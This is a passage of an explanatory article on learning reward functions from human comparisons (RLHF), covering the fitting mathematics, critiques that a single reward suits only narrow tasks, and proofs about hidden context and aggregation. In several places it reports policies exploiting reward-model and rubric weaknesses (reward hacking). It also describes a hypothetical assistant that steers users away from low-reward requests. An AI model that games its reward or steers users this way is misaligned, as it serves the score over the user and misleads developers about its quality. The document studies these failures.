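# When learning reward functions from human comparisons is a suitable method, and where it breaks down

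## How a reward function is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People pick the better of two outputs the system produced for the same request. From many such picks, developers estimate a reward function, a rule that gives each output in each situation a number, with higher numbers meaning better outputs. They then train the system to produce outputs that get high numbers. The first RLHF experiments with deep neural networks, in 2017, used Atari games and similar control problems. In 2022 OpenAI named RLHF as the technique behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and other developers of leading language models adopted it too.

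A game has one aim, and a spectator can usually tell whether the player is getting closer to it, while a chatbot takes questions from millions of people who want different things for different reasons. How well the method carries over from games to chatbots depends on what developers ask people, what they record of the answers, and how they use those records in training.

### From pairs of outputs to a reward model

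Developers first train a language model on written examples of good answers, so that it can answer questions in an orderly way. The RLHF Book (2026), a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives figures for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard. This first stage used roughly 10,000 written examples. OpenAI then collected human judgements on 33,000 prompts, and used 31,000 prompts for the final round of training.

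The system being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and produces at least two answers, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. A person reads them and marks the better one, which makes one comparison. OpenAI's workers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons.

Many interfaces also ask how much better the winning answer is. Anthropic's early work on its assistant Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so workers could not declare a tie, but Anthropic trained only on which answer had won. Meta used the size of the preference when training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a win only means that an answer was preferred to the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

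Next comes the reward model, the trained network that estimates the reward function from the comparisons. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer together. To fit it, developers need an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for the two answers, and r(x, y) for the reward of answer y. The model then gives the chance that a person prefers y as

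P(y over y′ given x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. If y has a reward of 2 and y′ a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose y 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the prediction at 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary. Doubling the original rewards to 4 and 2 increases the difference to 2 and raises the prediction to 88%.

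Fitting runs this calculation backwards. Developers know the choices and look for the rewards that make them most probable. For each comparison in which a person preferred y, they compute the loss

loss = −log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

and adjust the network to make the average loss as small as possible. With the rewards 2 and 1, a person who picks y produces a loss of 0.31, and one who picks y′ produces a loss of 1.31. The adjustment is larger for the second person. Its push on the gap between the two rewards is proportional to the probability that the reward model had given to the losing answer: 0.27 when the person picks y, 0.73 when the person picks y′. If 73 people out of 100 pick y, the pushes balance at a gap of about 1, and the fit settles there.

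People's choices break the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions in ways that matter for general assistants. The model is still a practical way to fit a reward function, because it needs only the winner of each pair, and the fitted function can score answers that nobody has compared.

### Training the policy against the reward model

Once the reward model is trained, people no longer need to judge each answer. The policy answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the standard set-up, each episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the policy gets a single score for the whole answer. That score reflects how the advice might work out for the user a month later only as far as the people who judged similar answers considered it.

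Developers do not simply maximise the score. The reward model has learned from comparisons between answers of the kind that the policy produced at the start, and on text unlike any of those its scores can be high for no good reason. Training past the point where higher scores still mean better outputs is called overoptimisation. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Training then maximises the average, over prompts and over the policy's own answers, of

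r(x, y) − β · log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ),

where π is the probability that the policy now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is a number that the developers choose. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A large β keeps the policy near its old behaviour, and a small β lets the reward model decide more.

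Suppose the starting policy produces the same two answers, y and y′, equally often, and their rewards are 2 and 1. The best policy under this formula multiplies the odds of y against y′ by e^(1/β). Within this pair, it produces y 73% of the time with β at 1 and 88% of the time with β at 0.5. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost never produces y′, although 27% of people would prefer it.

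The penalty limits overoptimisation but does not eliminate it. NVIDIA observed in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller than the policy. Using a reward model that reasons in writing before scoring helped, but substantial failures remained. Developers also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so that the reward model is trained on the kinds of answers it has to score. For example, Meta collected its comparison data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

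Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with β · log(π/π₀). It uses the same data and the same assumption about how people choose, so doubts about either also apply to it.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a programmer can write the reward function by hand when the aim is easy to put into a formula, such as raising the score in a game or reducing the energy that a machine uses. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a technique for cases where an explicit reward function is hard to write. For example, people can recognise a clear explanation or a kind reply, but nobody has a formula for either.

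A system can also be trained to imitate people performing the task, as in the first stage. But this requires people who can do the task well, and it provides no examples of what to avoid. A comparison includes a bad example along with the better one, and the person making it need not be able to produce either. Judging a result can be easier than producing it or specifying what makes it good. For example, most people can tell which of two soups tastes better, but far fewer could cook the better one, and hardly anyone could write down a rule for what makes it better. Lambert's textbook treats the ease of judging compared with performing as a main reason why comparison data works so well.

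Judging an answer is not always easier than writing one. Finding the one bad clause in a forty-page contract may take a lawyer about as long as drafting the contract did, and a judge in a hurry will pick the version that reads better. The method then rewards whatever looks right to the judge. It therefore depends on judges who can tell whether an answer is right or only looks right in the time they have, which is hard with long or technical answers.

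Scores out of five or ten would carry more information than a choice between two answers, but workers would all have to use the scale in the same way. One worker's four may be another's three, and a worker may grow stricter over an afternoon. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the example of a single sentence about Paris as the capital of France. A worker scoring it alone has to decide what separates a four from a five, whereas a worker who sees it next to a shorter answer only has to pick one. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on such relative judgements and keeps the scores as side information. Each choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so developers need a great many of them. A small contract with a data supplier costs around half a million dollars.

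### Narrow tasks, broad assistants and context

In the formulas above, x stands for only the prompt, but a person's judgement depends on the whole context, meaning everything about the situation, the person and the purpose that affects which output is better. For example, most people who ask for a quick dinner recipe may prefer noodles in peanut sauce to an omelette, but the noodles could kill someone with a nut allergy. The reward model can learn to score the noodles low when the prompt mentions the allergy. Otherwise, it ranks the two dishes the same way for everyone who types the same words.

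How much this matters depends on the task. A narrow task has one purpose and a limited range of situations, and people know how to weigh what matters in it. For example, a three-sentence summary of a news article for a newsletter should be accurate and short and should keep the main point, and an editor has a fair idea of how much detail to give up for brevity. The reward model receives the article, which supplies most of the context.

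A broadly scoped assistant is a system meant to help many people with many kinds of task, often over a long time. For example, one family might use an app for a tax return, a child's homework and a quarrel with the neighbours, from one year to the next. What makes an answer good varies by request, and the app may never receive much of the information that determines it, such as how the quarrel began or whether the child is tired.

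The choice of judge complicates learning from comparisons. Most comparisons for the best-known models come from paid workers who follow written instructions and often judge answers to questions that somebody else asked. The people who wrote the prompts would know the context, but they may favour answers that agree with them, a concern Lambert credits to the researcher John Schulman. Lambert lists this among the questions that researchers have yet to settle.

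### Other training signals in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. For mathematics and programming, developers mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. In a typical setup, described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the training system sends each answer to the checker or reward model for that kind of task. Solutions to 2,847 competition programming problems earn a reward of 1 if they pass all the tests and 0 otherwise. In further training on mathematics and science, a second language model judges whether the answer is correct. Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so many developers drop the closeness penalty when they train on them, as the RLHF Book notes. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training without the penalty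 on a single set of software tasks raised that model's score on one coding benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%.

Developers increasingly use written rubrics for tasks without a checkable answer. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, and an AI judge assesses each one before the results are combined into a single score. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with rubrics, used the policy itself as the judge, and reported that a minimal set of human annotations was enough. A rubric is easier to inspect than a network trained on comparisons, but it is still a stand-in for what people want. In an experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without it preferred the model before training.

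Automatic checks have replaced human comparisons for many tasks with one clear standard of success. Comparisons remain in use mainly for open-ended conversation with broadly scoped assistants, where tone, clarity and overall helpfulness matter and no program can check them. They now often serve as training data for an AI judge. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained such a judge partly on HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences, and on votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same two sources. For the chat training of Nemotron 3.5 Super, the company again added newly collected preference data.

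## The argument that the method fits only narrow tasks

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a reward function can represent what people want from a system with a small, well-defined job, but not what they want from a system meant to help someone with everything for years. On this view, a general assistant trained on comparisons may fall short even if developers collect more comparisons and use a larger reward model. A research brief from the Technical University of Munich, IEAI (2026), cites the paper for the point that most widely used systems rest on the assumption that behaviour in line with people's preferences is also in line with their values.

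### What a single number assumes

A reward function gives each option a number, so it fits only a person who, given any two options, prefers one or finds them equally good. Decision theorists call this property completeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think completeness fails when values are not commensurable, meaning that the person cannot trade them against each other on one scale. They imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good.

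*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) sets out the small-improvement test, the usual way to tell such a gap from a tie. Suppose that staying now comes with an extra €20 a month. If the two options had been exactly equal, the money would decide the matter, so someone who is still torn did not find them equal. A reward function cannot represent this person's preferences. If staying and leaving both have a reward of 5, staying with the extra money gets more than 5 and beats leaving.

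The argument is consistent with one number sometimes covering several values. Wang points out that apples and oranges differ in kind, yet a shopper may be quite definite about how many apples make up for a missing orange. Any failure of comparison is between two particular options for a particular person.

Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps are real. *The Specification Trap* (2025) follows Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure, so no correct weights exist. A minority think that hard choices are hard only because people know too little. If they are right, a correct ranking exists and a person's wavering is ordinary error, which many comparisons might average out. Wang appeals to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. He would probably have been just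 as torn if he had known exactly what he would achieve in the war and how his mother would fare without him.

A defender of reward functions can also argue, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson has, that people should have complete preferences because incomplete ones open them to exploitation. Someone who has the option of staying with the extra €20 a month sees no reason to refuse to swap it for leaving, and then no reason to refuse to swap leaving for staying without the money. The two swaps leave this person €20 a month worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that people can keep incomplete preferences and avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down.

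The classic justification for representing preferences with a single number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. They showed that preferences can be represented by one utility function if they are complete and meet three further conditions. Lambert concedes in his RLHF textbook that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF.

The argument so far needs hardly any data, because if a person has even one pair of options they cannot compare, no reward function represents their preferences exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental studies that found such incomplete preferences in real people. But every reward model is an approximation, and an inexact one can still be useful. It would take data to learn how often people bring such choices to an assistant, and how much harm it does to rank the options anyway.

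### Where people do trade values off

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the use of reward functions for decisions that don't involve sharp practical or moral dilemmas. People buying groceries weigh quality against cost, people planning a journey weigh time against comfort, and a pupil checking a maths solution weighs correctness against length. They usually know how much of one they would give up for the other. Their preferences are then complete within that context, and a single number can represent them.

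Travel is an odd example for this argument, because Wang uses a holiday as a case of incommensurable options. Barcelona has Gaudí's buildings and Lisbon is cheaper, but a slightly lower fare to Lisbon may not settle the choice. Wang adds that tossing a coin is perfectly reasonable here, though it would not be for Sartre's student. This suggests a different explanation for why reward functions do well in everyday tasks. People's preferences may have gaps there too, but an arbitrary ranking of Lisbon and Barcelona does the traveller very little harm.

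A task can also be small in scope and still be hard to score with a single number. Wang describes research on how far a donated liver should travel before doctors offer it to a patient. Wider sharing evens out access between regions but lengthens transport and raises the risk to the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and discarded those that did worse than another policy on every count. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers because there is no agreed rate for trading regional fairness against deaths. Allocating livers has one purpose and few relevant facts, but it is not narrow in the sense that matters for reward learning, because people do not know how to weigh what is at stake.

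### Good of its kind and good for the user

Developers typically ask the people who compare outputs how well a robot achieves its goal, or how well an answer follows the instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the replies judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". A worker who compares two cover letters judges them as cover letters, and is not asked whether the user should apply for the job or should be writing applications at three in the morning for the fifth night in a row.

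Combined, such judgements can produce something that nobody would endorse. In another of their examples, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. These honest answers show what people would enjoy, but not what they would think right once they had considered the writers who own the stories.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer from this that a reward model fitted to judgements of one kind will be a reasonable guide within that context but is unlikely to generalise beyond it. The first claim follows from what the workers judged, but the second is a prediction about trained networks that only experiments can settle. It could be wrong, because a network that has seen millions of judgements about cover letters, recipes and condolence notes might pick up a good deal about what is good for people in general.

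### From local systems to an assistant for everything

According to this argument, reward learning suits only systems of local scope. A local system, such as a route planner or an image classifier, does a bounded amount of work on a given input and then stops, and its task does not depend on what happens afterwards. A system of global scope follows instructions in many areas of life, keeps running from one task to the next, and has a model of the world that includes itself and its user. Today's personal agents, which send email and make purchases for their users, are much closer to global scope than the chatbots of 2022 were.

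Each of these two kinds of system gives alignment researchers a different task. In narrow value learning, a term from the researcher Paul Christiano, a system learns what people want from it in one job. Ambitious value learning tries to model what a person values overall, including how that person forms new preferences. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a reward function learned from comparisons can be adequate for the narrow task, but developers of general assistants have taken on the ambitious one.

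A possible intermediate remedy is to train a separate reward model for each value and let the context set the weights. Suppose one answer scores 9 for correctness and 2 for brevity, and another scores 7 and 8. For homework, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first answer wins by 8.3 to 7.1. For a quick reminder, with equal weights, it loses by 5.5 to 7.5. The user could switch weights by choosing a mode, or the developer could set them in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

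Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may be good enough for bounded systems, but they describe it as solving several narrow problems and combining the answers. They also see a danger in it for systems that optimise across contexts. Suppose R(s, c) is the reward for situation s in context c, and training maximises the total reward over a month of use. If the assistant receives an average reward of 9 for a recipe and 4 for help in a dispute with a landlord, it gains by steering the user away from the dispute and towards recipes. Standard RLHF doesn't directly create this incentive because it scores one answer at a time, but training on long episodes could. They suggest a system that ranks outcomes within a given sequence of contexts and has no preference between sequences, though they say that nobody yet knows how to build one at scale.

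An assistant that serves someone for years faces a further difficulty, because the person's preferences change. When they change because the person learns new facts, the assistant could aim at what the person would want if better informed. But people also take up an art in order to learn to love it, or adapt to bad conditions until they stop wanting better ones. In these cases, more information does not settle whether the assistant should serve the earlier or later preferences. Preferences also depend on other people. A parent wants things for a child's sake, and some people want what an oppressive custom has taught them to want, but a comparison records only the choice and not where it came from.

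### The standard of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its role, which for a general assistant are those of a good assistant. In their sketch, a good assistant does not assume that it knows what someone wants, and is wary of applying their preferences from one part of life to another. It recognises when a choice is hard, and helps the person decide well without pretending to know which option is better. It gives weight to the person's values, which may matter more than their current request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and refuses to harm them when asked.

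For the person deciding whether to emigrate, a reward function has to rank staying against leaving, and a policy trained on it will push them toward the higher-ranked option. A good assistant might instead explain the visa rules, work out the monthly cost of the poorer life, ask what the person could not bear to lose, and leave the decision open.

This proposal conflicts with RLHF less than it seems to. In an interview on *Beyond Preference Alignment*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tan Zhi-Xuan distinguishes between using comparisons to learn about a standard and making preferences themselves the target. Zhi-Xuan says that developers who ask workers which answer is more helpful or less harmful are already learning about a standard, but describe this as targeting preferences. The penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point fits this reading, because it shows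 that developers do not trust the learned reward enough to maximise it outright.

Comparisons can serve as evidence only where a fact or a community's standards determine the right answer. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for workers. They can extend the developers' own judgement to new cases, provide evidence about a fact or a community's standards, or decide with some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public might. OpenAI described InstructGPT as aligned to its researchers' preferences, and favoured workers who agreed with those researchers at least 75% of the time. Anthropic, in its early work, let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. In Coyne's view, comparisons can be evidence about whether a medication dose is correct or whether a phrase is offensive. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and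 no independent standard settles the matter, somebody has to decide, because comparisons cannot be evidence of a right answer.

### Putting the context into the prompt

The most direct reply to the claim about contexts is that a reward function already depends on context. In r(x, y), x can hold anything, including the question, the user's allergies and the history of the quarrel with the neighbours. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) defend a version of this reply in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They observe that most comparisons call for what the economist Amartya Sen named non-basic judgements, which some further fact about the situation could reverse. They therefore argue that developers should state the context and ask for a preference given that context.

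They support this with an inequality. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers in the real context c, let Δ̂(c) be the model's estimate of it when told c, and let Δ̂(ĉ) be the estimate under the context ĉ that the model has guessed. Then

|Δ − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|.

For example, someone with a nut allergy might ask for a quick dinner, and an omelette might truly be better than peanut noodles by 5. A model that knows about the allergy estimates the difference as 4, so the first term, its distance from the true value, is 1. A model that guesses there is no allergy prefers the noodles by 1, so the second term, the distance between the two estimates, is 5. Most of the error here comes from the wrong guess. Pitis and colleagues conclude that if reward models judge well once they have the context, the remaining problem is finding out the context. Experiments are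 needed to test whether they do judge well with it.

The reply succeeds in principle against the claim that a reward function cannot vary with context. But it has a drawback, which Pitis and colleagues acknowledge. A prompt may never fully specify what the user intends, and a context can be so complete that it includes the words "the preferred answer is the omelette". Predicting the preference is then trivial, but finding the context is as hard as answering the question. For an assistant that knows someone for years, most of the difficulty may lie in finding the full context that x is assumed to describe.

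The reply also does not address the argument about commensurability. Pitis and colleagues assume that each answer has a single value once the intent is fixed. Sartre's student could have described his situation over a hundred pages without resolving his difficulty.

### Recording that a choice is hard

Developers could let people report a tie when they prefer neither option, but a tie is the wrong way to record a gap in someone's preferences. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties and finds benefits in its experiments, though it had no comparisons in which people had marked ties themselves. In the simplest model, people report a tie whenever two rewards lie within some distance of each other, say 1 point. The would-be emigrant clearly prefers staying with one pay rise to staying without one, and staying with two to staying with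 one, so the rewards for these three options span more than 2 points. The person may be torn between leaving and each of the three, but no reward for leaving can lie within 1 point of both the lowest and the highest.

Forcing a choice has its own cost. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a rational person who cares about two things and, when made to choose, weighs them slightly differently each time. Let d₁ and d₂ be the advantage of the first option on each count, t the average weight on the first count, and τ the spread of that weight. The chance of choosing the first option is then about

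Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where Φ, like σ, turns any number into a probability. If staying is better by 6 for freedom and worse by 6 for security, with t at 0.55 and τ at 0.1, the person chooses to stay 69% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model turns 69% into a reward gap of 0.8, just as it would for somebody who mildly and rather carelessly prefers tea to coffee. When one option is clearly better on both counts, the same person chooses it practically every time.

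Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current practice is "flawed from the start". In their model, if a machine treats a person's wavering as error and has no doubt about its own estimate, deferring to the person is never its best choice. They would let people declare two options incomparable and would learn several utilities, ranking one option above another only when it dominates. Wang doubts that a button marked "incommensurable" would help, since few people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. Wang instead suggests training several reward models with different weights and treating their disagreement as the sign of a hard choice. For example, suppose staying scores 8 for freedom and 2 for security, and leaving scores 2 for freedom and 8 for security. A model that puts a weight of 0.4 on freedom scores leaving higher, by 5.6 to 4.4, and one that puts 0.6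 on it scores staying higher by the same margin. If the security of staying rises from 2 to 3, the models still disagree, as the small-improvement test requires. Wang has not tested this on a trained system.

All these proposals keep the comparisons but drop the single number, on the assumption that it is the problem. A possible objection is that the single number is not at fault. Workers compare answers, and two answers about a hard choice may be easy to rank even when the options themselves are not. Most people would probably prefer a reply that sets out both sides of emigrating to one that tells the user to emigrate. A reward function could then rank nearly all answers even if the user could not rank many of the lives open to them. This objection seems right for an assistant that only gives advice. It helps less with an agent that acts, such as one that allocates someone's savings, because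 the agent has to choose between the options themselves.

### Whose judgement sets the standard

The proposal to aim at a role has the same problem. Wang objects that the standards of a role can themselves produce incommensurable options. A good assistant respects the user's decisions and also protects the user from harm, but the role does not determine how much of one to give up for the other when someone asks at midnight for help with a furious resignation letter. Writing the standards down does not solve this. *The Specification Trap* argues that when systems are trained on written principles, something must still decide which principle comes first in a given case, and the principles do not contain that decision.

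Somebody must also supply the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society should negotiate them, and that developers can then train assistants on people's judgements of good assistance, using RLHF or other methods. Wang expects preference data to stay important because data on people's choices are abundant and because the alternatives rely more on experts, which makes them less democratic. Coyne would collect separate sets of judgements for accuracy, offensiveness, tone and political controversy, each from the people best placed to give them, but acknowledges that someone would still have to choose how much weight each set gets.

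Both sides expect to keep collecting comparisons, but they disagree about what to ask. Workers asked "Which answer do you prefer?" may mix their own tastes with guesses about the user's life. "Which answer better leaves the decision to the user?" is a narrower question, closer to the tasks in which reward functions do well. Asking it instead helps to the extent that people agree more about what makes good assistance than about what makes a good life, and researchers would have to ask people to find out whether they do.

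## What comparisons can and cannot reveal, mathematically

However developers word the question, the reward model receives only a record of which answer won each comparison. Collecting more comparisons supplies some of the information missing from that record, but some would still be missing even if developers could ask everyone about every pair of answers. Proofs can establish what would still be missing, without any experiment.

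### When a reward function fits the choices

The method works when the choice rates for different pairs are consistent with one another. The Bradley-Terry model derives choice rates from differences in reward, so odds multiply along a chain. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time, which are odds of 3 to 1 in both cases. The model then predicts that they prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no reward function can reproduce all three rates under this model.

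Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the general condition. Let P(x, y, y′) be how often the data contain prompt x with y as the winner and y′ as the loser. A Bradley-Terry reward exists exactly when some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that people compared. The left side is the odds that y beats y′, and the reward is the logarithm of h. With rates of 75%, 75% and 90%, h could be 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C.

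A Bradley-Terry reward always exists if developers draw the winning answers from one source and the losing answers from another, and the two draws for each prompt are independent. If they instead make each winner by editing the loser, the two answers depend on each other, and such a reward may not exist.

Developers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model without checking whether it describes the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the actual choice rates on the compared pairs, as measured by average Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% and A over C 60%, with equally many comparisons of each pair. The fitted model predicts about 62%, 62% and 73%, which preserves the order of the three options but gets every rate wrong. If nobody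 had compared A with C, the model would match the other two rates exactly and predict 90% for the missing pair.

More data does not remove this error. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with 131,072 comparisons, predicted choice rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when a Bradley-Terry reward existed and 6.6 points when none did.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested the condition on human votes from the chatbot comparison website Chatbot Arena. The test adds up the logarithms of the odds around a loop, from A to B to C and back to A. If the odds come from a reward function, the total must be zero. Across 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots, loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing warns that pooling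 votes from different visitors and prompts can itself create loops. On this evidence, a single score per chatbot summarises the pooled votes fairly well, but the test does not show whether those scores measure what people value.

### How much data the fit needs

Even when a reward function exists, developers have to estimate it from a finite number of comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues show that the number they need depends on two quantities. The margin is the gap in true reward between two answers, and a wide one survives a moderate error in the estimate. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs tie together the answers that the reward model will later have to rank. For any margin k, with high probability,

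share of pairs ranked correctly ≥ share of pairs with a margin of at least k − D·C / (k²·λ),

where λ is the connectivity, D is a constant, and C is a term that grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks with the number of comparisons. Halving k makes the last term four times as large, so close calls need far more data than clear ones.

Connectivity depends on which pairs developers choose. Suppose people who ask for a dinner recipe compare pasta dishes with each other and curries with each other, but never a pasta dish with a curry. Adding 10 to the reward of every curry would change none of the predictions for these pairs, so another million such comparisons would not reveal which cuisine people prefer. A few hundred comparisons between pasta dishes and curries might reveal that preference.

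To test this in practice, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested the models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, using another reward model's labels as the standard. Two safety datasets had wide margins but low connectivity to the test data, and models trained on them reached 74% and 75% accuracy. A third dataset, SHP, had the highest connectivity and the narrowest margins, and gave 78%. UltraFeedback's own training data did well on both measures and gave 82%. Four datasets is a small sample, and training data from the same source as the test data would be expected to do best, but margins alone don't easily explain why SHP beat the two safety datasets.

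### Hidden context and the average win rate

Hidden context is anything that affected a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's training data, such as who the person was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit learns a reward that ranks outputs by their average win rate against the alternatives, as the voting rule Borda count ranks candidates.

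Suppose that 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

With equally many comparisons of each pair, the fitted rewards are about 1.5 for B, 1.0 for A and 0 for C, so B ranks first even though a majority prefers A to B. The reward model predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, but the actual rate is 45%. If C is removed, A ranks first.

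Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, nudging the reward of any one answer cannot reduce the loss, and this requires that

average win rate of y = average over the alternatives z of σ( r(y) − r(z) ).

The right side rises with r(y), so the answer with the higher win rate must have the higher reward. The proof assumes one prompt, unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any reward to each answer. Real reward models share their parameters across prompts, so their rewards may match the win-rate order only roughly.

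There is a case for putting B first, since nobody ranks it last, while 45% of the raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with intense but narrower support, and note the old complaint that it rewards blandness. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of readers. One strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers a medium length. The medium summary gets the highest win rate, although either the long or the short one would satisfy readers more on average.

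The influence of C is harder to defend. If developers draw the answers for each comparison at random, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a tenth of the answers. That share depends on the policy that generated the answers, not on what people want. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. Near-copies have the same effect, which matters for language models because they often produce the same answer in slightly different words.

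Raters can also exploit the rule. If everyone in the 55% group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the average win rates would become 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, and A would come first.

Developers can restore the majority's choice by having several people judge each pair and training only on the winner of the vote. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the method into a different voting rule, which counts how many contests each answer wins. A then comes first with two wins, but the reward model can no longer distinguish a 55% majority from a unanimous one. The way developers collect the labels matters a lot. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair.

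### What people would gain on average

A majority vote may be the wrong target as well. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises US school students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while it is worth 10 to the other 20%. On average the information is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the reward model learns to score responses without it higher.

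If the grant information were worth only 2 to the poorer students, its average value would be −0.4, and leaving it out would be right by this standard. Every student would still make the same choices, so the comparisons would be identical in the two cases, and no method of analysing them could give the right answer in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always recover the order of the average utilities.

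Hidden context does less harm when it acts like ordinary noise. Suppose tired raters misjudge each answer by a random amount. If these errors are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, the learned order matches the order of the averages. The two orders can differ when hidden context affects some answers much more than others, as income does with the grant information.

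*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that if each user answers the same question any fixed number of times, two populations can produce identical data and have opposite average rankings. Repeating questions therefore can't guarantee the correct average ranking, even if people who care more answer more consistently. Keeping track of who answered is somewhat more promising. Shirali and colleagues find that just knowing which two comparisons came from the same person allows a partial correction.

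In theory, RLHF can lose a large share of the achievable average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss as the ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the trained policy achieves. When training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, this ratio can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices follow their utilities, or have no limit, depending on which pairs developers sample. These are worst cases and don't indicate how much users of an actual chatbot lose.

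### Learning a distribution of rewards

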